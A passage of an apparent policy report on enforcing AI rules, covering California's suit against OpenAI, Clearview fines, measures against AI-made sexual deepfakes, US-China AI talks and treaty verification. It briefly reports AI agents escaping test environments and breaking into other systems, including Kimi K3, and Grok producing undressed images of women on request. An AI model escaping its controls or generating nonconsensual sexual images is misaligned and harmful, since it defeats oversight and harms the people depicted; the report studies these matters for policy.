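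The suit makes two claims, neither of which needs a law about AI. One is public nuisance, which in California means a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community. The other is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI deceived the public with its assurances about monitoring and secure testing.

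California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices, end the alleged nuisance, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the conduct, according to the complaint and Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted only 80 losses of control, the maximum would be $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it counted a million misled customers, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

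OpenAI responds that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack. Pointing to other companies with the same problem is a weak defence if OpenAI's precautions were unreasonable, but it could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry and that no known method would have been reliable.

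The court has not decided any of this. Bonta has to prove the allegations and show that a danger to computers in general counts as a public nuisance even though the known victims were particular organisations. California courts have read nuisance law broadly before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a ruling against paint manufacturers that had promoted lead paint for homes knowing it was dangerous, and the companies later settled for $305 million. Oklahoma's highest court took a narrower view in 2021, when it threw out a nuisance judgment against an opioid manufacturer.

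At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, Boone reports. Florida's suit alleges public nuisance and negligence, and also claims strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

Lawsuits are slow and often depend on evidence that the defendant controls. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. But OpenAI is based in San Francisco and cannot ignore a California court for long. If an anonymous person abroad had carried out the same attack with a downloaded model, Bonta would have had nobody to sue.

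### Clearview AI: fines without payment

Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of its database to police forces. In *60 miliard tváří*, Vlačihová calls Clearview a test of Europe's tools for enforcing the GDPR, and says the test is going badly so far.

In 2022 the Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined Clearview €20 million for collecting images of Europeans' faces without a legal basis. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview is not known to have paid any of this total of nearly €96 million. It has no EU office and no assets there for regulators to seize, and American courts traditionally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments. A fine deters a violation when the probability of having to pay, multiplied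 by the size of the fine, exceeds the gain from the violation (*p* × *f* > *g*). Here *p* is close to zero, so raising the fine makes almost no difference.

Britain's Information Commissioner fined Clearview more than £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes Clearview's challenge to the Commissioner's jurisdiction. A tribunal ruled for Clearview in 2023 because its customers were foreign police and security agencies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal partly allowed the Commissioner's appeal and held that he did have jurisdiction. Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal, which held a three-day hearing in October 2026.

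British and EU privacy law apply to a company abroad if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain or the EU. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview denies monitoring anyone and says a deletion order could end its business. Clearview also argues that the law does not cover work for foreign states. Privacy International, a charity supporting the UK Information Commissioner, replies that only states can claim immunity, not their private suppliers.

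If the Commissioner won, his legal authority would be settled, but he would still have no assets to seize. European campaigners have therefore begun to turn to criminal law. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, who could face arrest in Europe if convicted.

Regulators have had more success with Clearview's customers. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, for using Clearview's app unlawfully. Clearview has also had to obey courts in its own country, the United States. In 2022 it settled a case under Illinois's biometric privacy law by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies nationwide. European authorities can therefore largely control whether their own police use Clearview, but have been unable to stop it from collecting images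 of Europeans' faces.

### Do such rules burden the compliant and miss the rest?

Critics of these rules can point to New York City, which since 2023 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the results. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. All 391 were identifiable and within the city's reach, but the law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. The researchers therefore could not tell how many of the other 373 were breaking the law and how many were exempt.

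This is good evidence that regulators can fail even with organisations within their reach. But the failure was partly due to a badly drafted law, which legislators can correct. For example, they could require employers to register every hiring tool and let inspectors decide which ones need an audit.

Compliance also costs small organisations more in proportion to their size. If documenting and testing a hiring system costs €50,000, an employer with 5,000 applicants a year pays €10 per applicant, and one with 100 pays €500. The small employer may give up the system, even if it was fairer than the manager who would read the applications instead. The AI Act sets lower maximum fines for small companies, but this doesn't reduce what they spend on compliance.

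Rules for organisations miss less of the harm when only those organisations can cause it. Only an employer can reject a job applicant, and only a lender can refuse a loan. Anyone who evades a rule on hiring software is therefore an employer, and a better-funded regulator could find many of them. But people can commit fraud or hack computers without running an organisation. A rule for banks and hospitals can require them to defend themselves against a criminal who runs the same model at home, but it does almost nothing to stop that person from using it.

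An employer might also try to escape regulation by sending applications to a screening company abroad. If that company had no European assets, it could ignore a fine, as Clearview has done. But the employer would still be the deployer, and a French regulator could order it to stop using the results.

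## What does action against AI-made sexual images show about dispersed users?

Rules for employers and hospitals do nothing about people who misuse AI at home. The best evidence on whether governments can restrain them comes from efforts to stop the use of AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Many people can make these images in private, and prosecutors, regulators and technology companies have all tried to stop it.

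Such images are a kind of deepfake, a realistic AI-made picture or video of a real person. "Nudify" websites sell the simplest version, a photograph altered so that the person in it appears naked.

### How widespread are the tools?

People with some technical skill can avoid websites by fine-tuning an open-weight image model to depict a particular person. They often share the result as a small file called a variant. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted these variants without generating any images. They collected the names, tags and download figures of every variant that uploaders to one large model-sharing site had labelled as a celebrity.

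Researchers found 34,439 deepfake variants, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. In a smaller, hand-labelled sample from two sites, 96% of about 2,000 deepfake variants depicted women. Not all the "celebrities" were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Neither total measures the number of abusive images. Only 14.5% of the variants were tagged "sexy", though the site's ban on sexual depictions of real people gave uploaders a reason to hide a sexual purpose. One variant can also produce any number of images. Hawkins and colleagues say that statistics on the images are unlikely to become available, because people make them on their own computers.

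The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 181 websites in March 2026 that could make sexual images from a photograph of a real person. Together they had about 40 million visitors a month, with each person counted once for every site they used.

Estimates of the market's size depend heavily on which sites researchers include. The ten busiest sites in the institute's list received 161 million visits in three months, or about 54 million a month. Mantzarlis (2025), in *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, reported just over 10 million visits to ten leading nudify sites in October 2025. The institute also included face-swapping and general image-editing sites with weak safeguards, which probably explains much of the difference. Many people may have visited those sites for innocent purposes.

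### Prosecuting the makers

In 2024 a Spanish juvenile court sentenced 15 pupils to a year's probation over AI-made nude images of girls at their school. The tool they used was still online weeks later, according to ABC 17 News' *San Francisco goes after websites that make AI deepfake nudes*.

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images, including AI-made ones, of people without their consent. The first conviction came in April 2026, when James Strahler of Ohio pleaded guilty to publishing such AI-made images, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. He had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 models on his phone, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*.

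In September, a judge sentenced the first man convicted under the Take It Down Act to 15 years in prison, as 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reported. The Act's maximum for publishing images of an adult is two years, so most of that sentence must reflect his other crimes. The threat of prison had not stopped him earlier, since Ars Technica's *First man convicted under Take It Down Act kept making AI nudes* (2026) says he kept making the images after his arrest.

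Strahler phoned and messaged his victims, which gave investigators evidence that a more careful offender would not have left. But many offenders know their victims, so the victims may be able to name a suspect. This makes punishment more likely than it is for an anonymous hacker abroad.

Someone who makes an image and never shows it to anyone is much harder to catch, because the victim doesn't know there is anything to report. The Take It Down Act doesn't cover this conduct, but Britain has made it a crime to create such images as well as to share them.

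### Removing the images

Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has also required websites and apps that host users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, explains that they must also remove any identical copies they know of. Each violation can cost a platform $53,088, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). A platform that ignored 1,000 valid requests could owe about $53 million.

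The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites as the duty took effect, Newsroom America reported. In September, the agency was asking the public to report platforms that had missed the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

The threat of a fine should work well against large platforms but not against foreign sites without American assets. Victims also have to find an image before they can report it, and the duty to remove identical copies doesn't cover a new image of the same person.

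### Suing the sites

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of several nudify sites in August 2024, but his office had trouble identifying them. The images "don't have any unique or identifying marks" that lead back to a website, his deputy said in the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024). Investigators found some operators by asking search and payment companies that had dealt with them, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*.

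In mid-2025, one company agreed to pay $100,000 and accept a permanent injunction, according to the Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025). By then, ten sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California. The total had risen to 11 by February 2026, when Chiu spoke to the publication Indicator for *San Francisco's City Attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*. Two defendants had settled, and he expected to win against at least three others because they had not responded to the suit. San Francisco may find it as hard to collect money from a company that ignores the court as European regulators have found it to collect from Clearview.

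Closing one site may also achieve less than it seems to. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that many of the 181 sites belonged to a smaller number of operators, who apparently kept spares in case they lost one. Prices had also fallen, to as little as $1 an image, when they should have risen if lawsuits had made the service scarce.

Legislators can instead ban the technology itself, but a broad ban may not survive in court. Minnesota passed one, and in July 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. Masnick (2026) condemns nudify apps in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* but considers Minnesota's law far too broad and "pretty clearly unconstitutional".

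### Cutting off advertising, hosting and payments

Nudify sites depend on ordinary technology companies. Cloudflare, for example, delivers web traffic for 104 of the 181 sites, although the institute says there is no sign that Cloudflare knows what the sites do. Such suppliers could disrupt the sites by refusing to serve them, but they would have to act together because a site can quickly switch suppliers.

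In June 2025 Meta sued a Hong Kong company behind a network of nudify apps that had advertised on Facebook and Instagram. But Mantzarlis found at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 such tools on Meta's platforms from 10 September to early December.

App stores eventually had more success. In March 2026 the institute could easily find nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores, but by June the same searches no longer showed them.

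A supplier's withdrawal can close a very large site. MrDeepfakes, a leading hub for sexual deepfakes, shut down in May 2025, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. A site can more easily survive losing a payment company, because it can take cryptocurrency instead. The model-sharing site where Hawkins and colleagues found the 34,439 variants took cryptocurrency after mainstream payment companies withdrew.

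### The Grok images

In late 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photos the women had posted. Grok replied in public with the altered images. The research group AI Forensics studied Grok's images from the last week of December and found that 53% showed people in "minimal attire", Computer Weekly reported. Of those people, 81% appeared to be women.

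X restricted image requests to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added safeguards against undressing people on 14 January. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted more than 428,000 posts between November and the end of March that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most came between late December and 11 January. About 33,000 came in February and 15,000 in March, and by then Grok appeared to have stopped complying.

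These are counts of requests, not images, and some of the decline may reflect fading publicity. Still, this is the clearest fall recorded anywhere in attempts to make such images, and it came after one company changed a model that it hosted itself.

British regulators helped create the pressure on X but have moved slowly. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, contacted X in early January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open on 14 October, when the regulator narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to have a site blocked in Britain.

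The law also limited what Ofcom could investigate. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reported that Ofcom could investigate the images on X but not the separate Grok service for creating them, because the Act didn't cover that kind of generation. The new safeguards didn't delete what Grok had already made. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still available many months after the scandal.

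### Did users move elsewhere?

The main evidence on displacement comes from Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. They studied three other forums before and after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025 and MrDeepfakes closed a week later.

The researchers needed to estimate what would have happened without these events. For each section of a forum that carried deepfakes, they built a "synthetic control" from other pornographic sections of the same forum:

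extra posts = *Y* − (*w*<sub>1</sub>*X*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*X*<sub>2</sub> + …).

Here *Y* is the number of posts in the deepfake section in a given week, and each *X* is the number in another section. The weights *w* make the combination follow *Y* as closely as possible before the events. The researchers then repeated the calculation for the other sections, treating each as if it had been the one affected, to see whether the deepfake section's change was unusual.

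| Forum section | Average extra posts per week | Rank of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Forum A, AI images and fakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Forum B, AI-generated | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Forum B, fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Forum B, celebrities | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| Anonymous message board, requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the message board, 86% were requests for AI-made or otherwise faked sexual images, often of the poster's girlfriend, wife, colleague or classmate.

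Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mostly moved activity to other sites. Their results show that activity on these forums didn't collapse, but they are weaker evidence that users moved, because the researchers did not follow individual users. MrDeepfakes averaged roughly 130 posts a week over about seven years (48,734 in total), so its former users would have had to become far more active to account for 737 extra posts a week on Forum A alone.

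Improving AI tools could also plausibly explain the rise. They would increase posts in the deepfake sections but not in the others, and the method would wrongly attribute that difference to the law and the closure. The rise on Forum A also began in March, before either event. The researchers suggest that users may have been anticipating the American law or reacting to a British deadline.

The data end in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to remove images and more than six months before Strahler's conviction. The study therefore tests how people reacted to the passage of a law, not to its enforcement.

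Nobody has measured how many people switched to private tools, but some users clearly know about them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that links from the messaging channels it examined led mostly to open-source AI tools and technology news, and less often to commercial nudify sites.

### What nobody has measured

Officials can count closed sites and convictions, but nobody knows how many AI-made sexual images people make each year or whether the number is falling. There also appears to be no public total of the images that platforms have removed under the Take It Down Act.

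Website traffic is a poor measure of the number of users, because it misses private use. If visits fell by 20% but half of the lost users switched to models on their own computers, the number of users would have fallen by only 10%. Traffic has not clearly fallen in any case. Visits to the ten sites that Mantzarlis tracked rose by 4% in the six months to October 2025.

Surveys of victims could include images from every source. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and another in which 13% of British teenagers had some experience of such an image. The questions and countries differed between the two surveys. To learn whether enforcement works, researchers would have to ask similar groups the same questions every year. Even then, many victims would not know that an image of them existed.

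### Casual and determined users

The measures that seem to have worked best removed easy ways to make these images. Someone who could use AI to undress a stranger in a photo by replying to a post on X now has to find another tool, and someone who searches an app store is less likely to find one there. Some people will give up, especially those acting on impulse.

Regular users need less help finding these sites. Among the ten busiest sites in the institute's list, 25% of visits came from search engines, 16% from links on other websites, and about 6% from social media and display advertising. More than half came directly, mostly from people who presumably already knew the address. Search engines and advertisers could therefore make a site much harder for newcomers to find without affecting many of its existing customers. None of these measures affects a person who has already downloaded a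 model and a variant.

Even determined users become easier to stop when they share the images they make. Much of the harm comes from humiliating the victim in front of other people, which usually requires a platform that can remove the image or an audience that can report it. A person using a private model to plan a biological attack does not need to publish anything beforehand.

Partial success also does more good against sexual images than against pandemic viruses, because the harm from images adds up case by case. The fall in requests to Grok almost certainly spared many women, even though dozens of other sites remained open. A similar fall in attempts to design a pandemic virus would offer little reassurance, since a single success could cause a pandemic.

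## Can states close the gaps between their jurisdictions?

A French regulator can order a French employer to stop using a foreign screening service, but French inspectors and police cannot act against the service in its home country without that country's consent. Extradition treaties usually cover only conduct that is a crime in both countries, so if one country bans publishing a dangerous model and its neighbour allows it, the neighbour will normally refuse to hand over the publisher.

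A government acting alone can block a foreign service, punish its local partners or set conditions for selling to its citizens. Italy's data protection authority has tried this with two AI companies. In 2023 it objected to how OpenAI handled personal data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check. In January 2025 the authority questioned DeepSeek, which answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the DeepSeek app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but Italians could still download the company's open-weight models. Unlike DeepSeek, OpenAI apparently wanted European customers enough to change its product for them.

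### What can move and what stays put

Data centres can be built outside a strict jurisdiction. In 2019 Singapore stopped approving new ones because of the land and electricity they used. Developers built in Johor instead, just across the border in Malaysia. Users hardly notice the distance. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a data centre 5,000 kilometres away adds

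2 × 5,000 / 200,000 = 0.05 seconds

to each exchange, and a language model often takes several seconds to answer.

Companies can also move their headquarters, though their former government may still claim authority over them. Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents, moved to Singapore in 2025. After Meta agreed to buy it that December, China's commerce ministry said it would review whether the deal complied with Chinese export rules.

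Customers are much harder to move. If complying with a European rule costs $50 million a year, a company that makes a profit of $400 million in Europe will comply, while one that makes $10 million will probably leave. A company can also stay and withhold a single product. In 2024 Meta, which earns billions in Europe, withheld from the EU its first open-weight models that could interpret images, and blamed unpredictable regulation.

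Governments that control suppliers have more power beyond their own borders. Data centres in Johor need American-designed chips, so the gap between jurisdictions is narrower for the United States than for almost any other country.

### When would rival states hold back?

A government may also decline to limit AI at home because it expects its rivals to benefit from the limits. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect one another, has two simple models of this problem. Suppose states A and B each decide whether to deploy a powerful but dangerous AI model or hold back. The numbers rate each outcome for each state from 0 (worst) to 4 (best). They are made up, and only the differences between them matter in these examples.

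In the first model, each state does best if it deploys alone:

| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A deploys** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by deploying and 3 by holding back. If B deploys, A gets 2 by deploying and 0 by holding back. A is therefore better off deploying in either case, and so is B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both deploy and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

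The second model exchanges the two highest payoffs, so that each state does best when both hold back:

| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A deploys** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

This is an assurance game, in which A's best choice depends on what it expects of B. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, A can expect 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from deploying. Holding back is better if

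4*p* > 2 + *p*, or *p* > 2/3.

Two states that would both prefer joint restraint can therefore still race, if each is only 60% confident in the other.

Inspections can help in both games, by raising *p* in the assurance game and by making cheating less attractive in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A breaks an agreement and B finds out with probability *d*, early enough to deploy as well. A then expects 4(1 − *d*) + 2*d* = 4 − 2*d*. If *d* is above one half, this is less than the 3 A would get by complying. But B must be able to respond before A has secured its advantage. If A publishes a dangerous model's weights, B might detect it immediately and still be unable to undo the harm.

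The prisoner's dilemma applies if deploying first brings a large and lasting military or economic advantage and the harm falls mostly on other people. AI for hacking an enemy's networks fits this description fairly well. The assurance game applies if the harm also reaches the state that deploys. An engineered virus crosses borders, and a model that escapes its developer's control may do its first damage in the developer's own country. The same two states could be in a prisoner's dilemma over hacking tools and an assurance game over models that help to design viruses.

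In arguing against a pause, the Internet Governance Project assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each rival would gain by continuing while the others stopped. President Trump's statements suggest a similar view. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He has also repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026)). President Xi Jinping speaks as if the two countries were in an assurance game. In November he urged them to address AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

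Speeches are weak evidence of what a government would do. Chinese models are some months behind American ones, and a country that is behind has a reason to call for restraint whatever it thinks of the danger, because it benefits if the leader slows down. Cooperation requires both governments to prefer joint restraint to deploying while the other holds back. If one of them would rather deploy whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma, it will deploy, and the other's best response is to deploy too.

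### The US-China talks of autumn 2026

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports a proposal that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. At a summit in Washington later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for such incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). The White House told reporters that they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, CBS News, 2026).

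Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. None of this limits what either country may deploy, but an alert could stop an accident from becoming a conflict. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an attack by the US government. A Chinese model could cause the same problem in the United States. MacCarthy cites cybersecurity researchers who say that Kimi K3 also escaped from its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems.

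Public statements do not explain how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert, who would staff the channel, or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government may be tempted to delay an alert because sending one reveals to a rival that one of its own companies has failed. It can also report only what it knows, which could be very little if developers are slow to tell it.

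Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule on overseas data centres took effect. The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed on basic safety rules. Such rules would go well beyond an alert channel, but neither government appears to have published any. On the same day, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI. The leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

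### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

Governments also deploy AI, including in autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on arms such as blinding lasers, met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate rules for autonomous weapons. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

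The convention's parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. On 21 November they settled for having an expert group draft an international instrument over 2027 and 2028, and they put off deciding whether it will be binding (Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026)).

Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the text grew weaker during the final night. Under the draft at about two in the morning, the experts were still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone. The parties have therefore not decided whether the instrument will ban anything. Løvold supports a treaty and regards the outcome as a defeat.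 The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward.

Supporters could avoid the veto by writing a treaty outside the convention, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. More than 160 countries joined the landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 five European countries that border Russia announced that they would leave because they no longer wanted to give up a weapon that Russia was using in Ukraine. They feared the outcome, shown in both payoff tables, of being the only side to hold back.

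### What a treaty would have to verify

Inspectors would need different evidence depending on what the treaty limits. To check a ban on large training runs, they would have to find data centres and learn what the chips were doing. A ban on publishing dangerous weights is easier to monitor because publication is visible, but preventing a violation would require testing models that developers still keep private. A limit on how governments use their own AI would be the hardest to check. For example, a software update could let a military drone attack without human approval, with no visible change to the drone.

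Ansari reports that several proposals for AI treaties are modeled on nuclear safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them.

| | Nuclear safeguards | A possible AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Material | About 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, could make a bomb | Chips, which inspectors can count, and weights, which anyone can copy |
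| Sites | More than 1,300 facilities and other locations | Probably hundreds of large AI data centres, and countless small servers |
| Inspectors | A few hundred, with legal rights of access | None with an international right of access |
| States | About 190 in the treaty, nine with nuclear weapons | Two with most of the computing power, but any country can run a copied model |

Plutonium takes a reactor and a chemical plant to produce, and instruments can detect its radiation. The IAEA aims to find out within about a month if a country has diverted enough separated plutonium for a bomb. Someone could copy the weights of Kimi K3 onto a set of disks in an afternoon, and the original would still be in place. A treaty could therefore control chips, which are physical objects, far better than weights.

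Even chips reveal less about their intended use than plutonium does, because they have many ordinary uses. Heavy power use can reveal a large data centre, but Ansari points out that it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari adds that no published study has measured how often it would cause false alarms. The accelerators that run one copy of K3 draw only about 20 kilowatts, as much as three home car chargers.

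IAEA inspectors use seals and cameras that reveal tampering but don't prevent it. Ansari thinks AI hardware should meet the same standard, although the tools a treaty most needs are the least developed. Secrets are also harder to protect in AI inspections. A nuclear inspector can weigh material without learning how to build a warhead, but an AI inspector with full access to a model's weights could steal the model.

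AI's one advantage is that an agreement on frontier training could begin with just two states, the United States and China. But both would have to accept inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require this of the five nuclear powers it recognises, though they accept inspections voluntarily. Arms control between Washington and Moscow is a closer precedent because each side inspected the other's missiles, but the last such treaty, New START, expired in February 2026.

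Nuclear inspections have a mixed record. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea expelled them, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Still, nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy thought possible by the 1970s. It is hard to know how much inspections contributed, since many countries had American protection or found the bomb too expensive.

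### Why other countries might refuse

Many governments worry more about depending on foreigners for AI than about AI being dangerous. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, summarises a workshop held on 17 June 2026, five days after the order against Fable 5. It reports that countries seeking "AI sovereignty" want reliable access to foreign models and some capacity of their own in case another government cuts them off. Most don't expect to become self-sufficient.

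The order strengthened this demand. Governments abroad were alarmed more by the United States having a "kill switch" than by the shared dangers that Fable 5's abilities might have brought to their attention. Middle powers and emerging economies tend to regard cross-border cyberattacks, biological threats and rogue agents as remote, and to care more about jobs and dependence on foreign companies.

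Open-weight models offer them a way to reduce that dependence. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and developers have made more than 200,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. A government that has built its public services on such models has good reason to oppose restrictions on publishing their successors.

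If the United States and China wrote the rules for everyone and enforced them by withholding chips, other countries might see the two as a cartel protecting its lead. India had a similar objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. It refused to sign and tested its own device in 1974. A country that rejects common AI rules could develop its own models or invite in developers whom the rules exclude.

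The Stanford memo discusses a bargain in which the United States guarantees access to frontier models in exchange for safety and security commitments. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly lets countries that give up nuclear weapons keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology. But many governments don't trust American guarantees. Countries would also need something to offer in return, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. A country that threatens to withhold such a resource may succeed only once, because its customers will then look for other suppliers.

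Common rules are still possible despite this desire for independence. Many national AI projects lack clear funding and expertise, as the memo acknowledges, so most countries will keep needing foreign models or chips. They could also change their attitude to shared dangers if a widely available model helped someone shut down a power grid.

### Agreements about a few shared dangers

MacCarthy argues that the United States and China can sustain cooperation on AI risks if the common interest is "clear, narrow, and technical", even while they fight over chips. He notes that their police already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centres. In a small precedent for AI, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can verify that the other is complying, but both have little to gain from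 letting a machine start a nuclear war.

A more demanding agreement might require every developer to test advanced models for their ability to help make biological weapons, and to withhold the weights of any that fail. Suppose that 20 developers worldwide could publish such a model and that each has a 5% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 64%. If 18 of them are in the United States and China, and the agreement reduces their chance to 0.5% each, the total falls to

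1 − 0.995<sup>18</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup> ≈ 18%.

Two countries could therefore remove most of the risk without waiting for others. But the two developers outside the agreement would then account for slightly more than half of the remaining risk, so other governments' consent would soon matter.

Other countries' consent should be easier to win for a narrow rule than for a broad one. A ban on models that can help design a pandemic virus would still let Brazil or Kenya run its own models in schools, hospitals and tax offices. The main dispute would probably be over who tests models for this ability. If only American and Chinese officials did, other countries might suspect them of unfairly failing foreign competitors' models. Scientists from several countries could run the tests jointly, though they would have to keep some details secret to avoid teaching people how to make a weapon.

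MacCarthy adds that his proposal to make American safety rules a condition of access to the US market would give China a reason to negotiate. The proposal would do little to produce an agreement on hacking, because both governments want to keep their best tools for spying on each other. They could more easily agree to report escaped agents, since that would be somewhat embarrassing but wouldn't require them to give up those tools.

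## Which policies are worth having if limits only delay or reduce use?

A narrow agreement between the United States and China would still leave some developers free to publish a dangerous model. Governments should therefore expect many limits on AI to delay or reduce harm without preventing it. They can compare four main policies on that basis: banning the training of the most dangerous systems, requiring a licence before release, giving a new model to trusted users first, and preparing society for when everyone has the model.

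| Policy | Whose compliance it needs | What it misses | Main costs | Harms it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training ban | Every developer that could build such a system, at home and eventually abroad | Secret projects, and cheaper systems that later reach the same ability | Lost benefits, and more surveillance as training gets cheaper | A system that escapes its developer's control |
| Licence before release | Developers that sell or publish models in the country | Use inside the developer's own company, and weights published abroad | Delays, and official power over what companies may release | Serious misuse that tests can predict |
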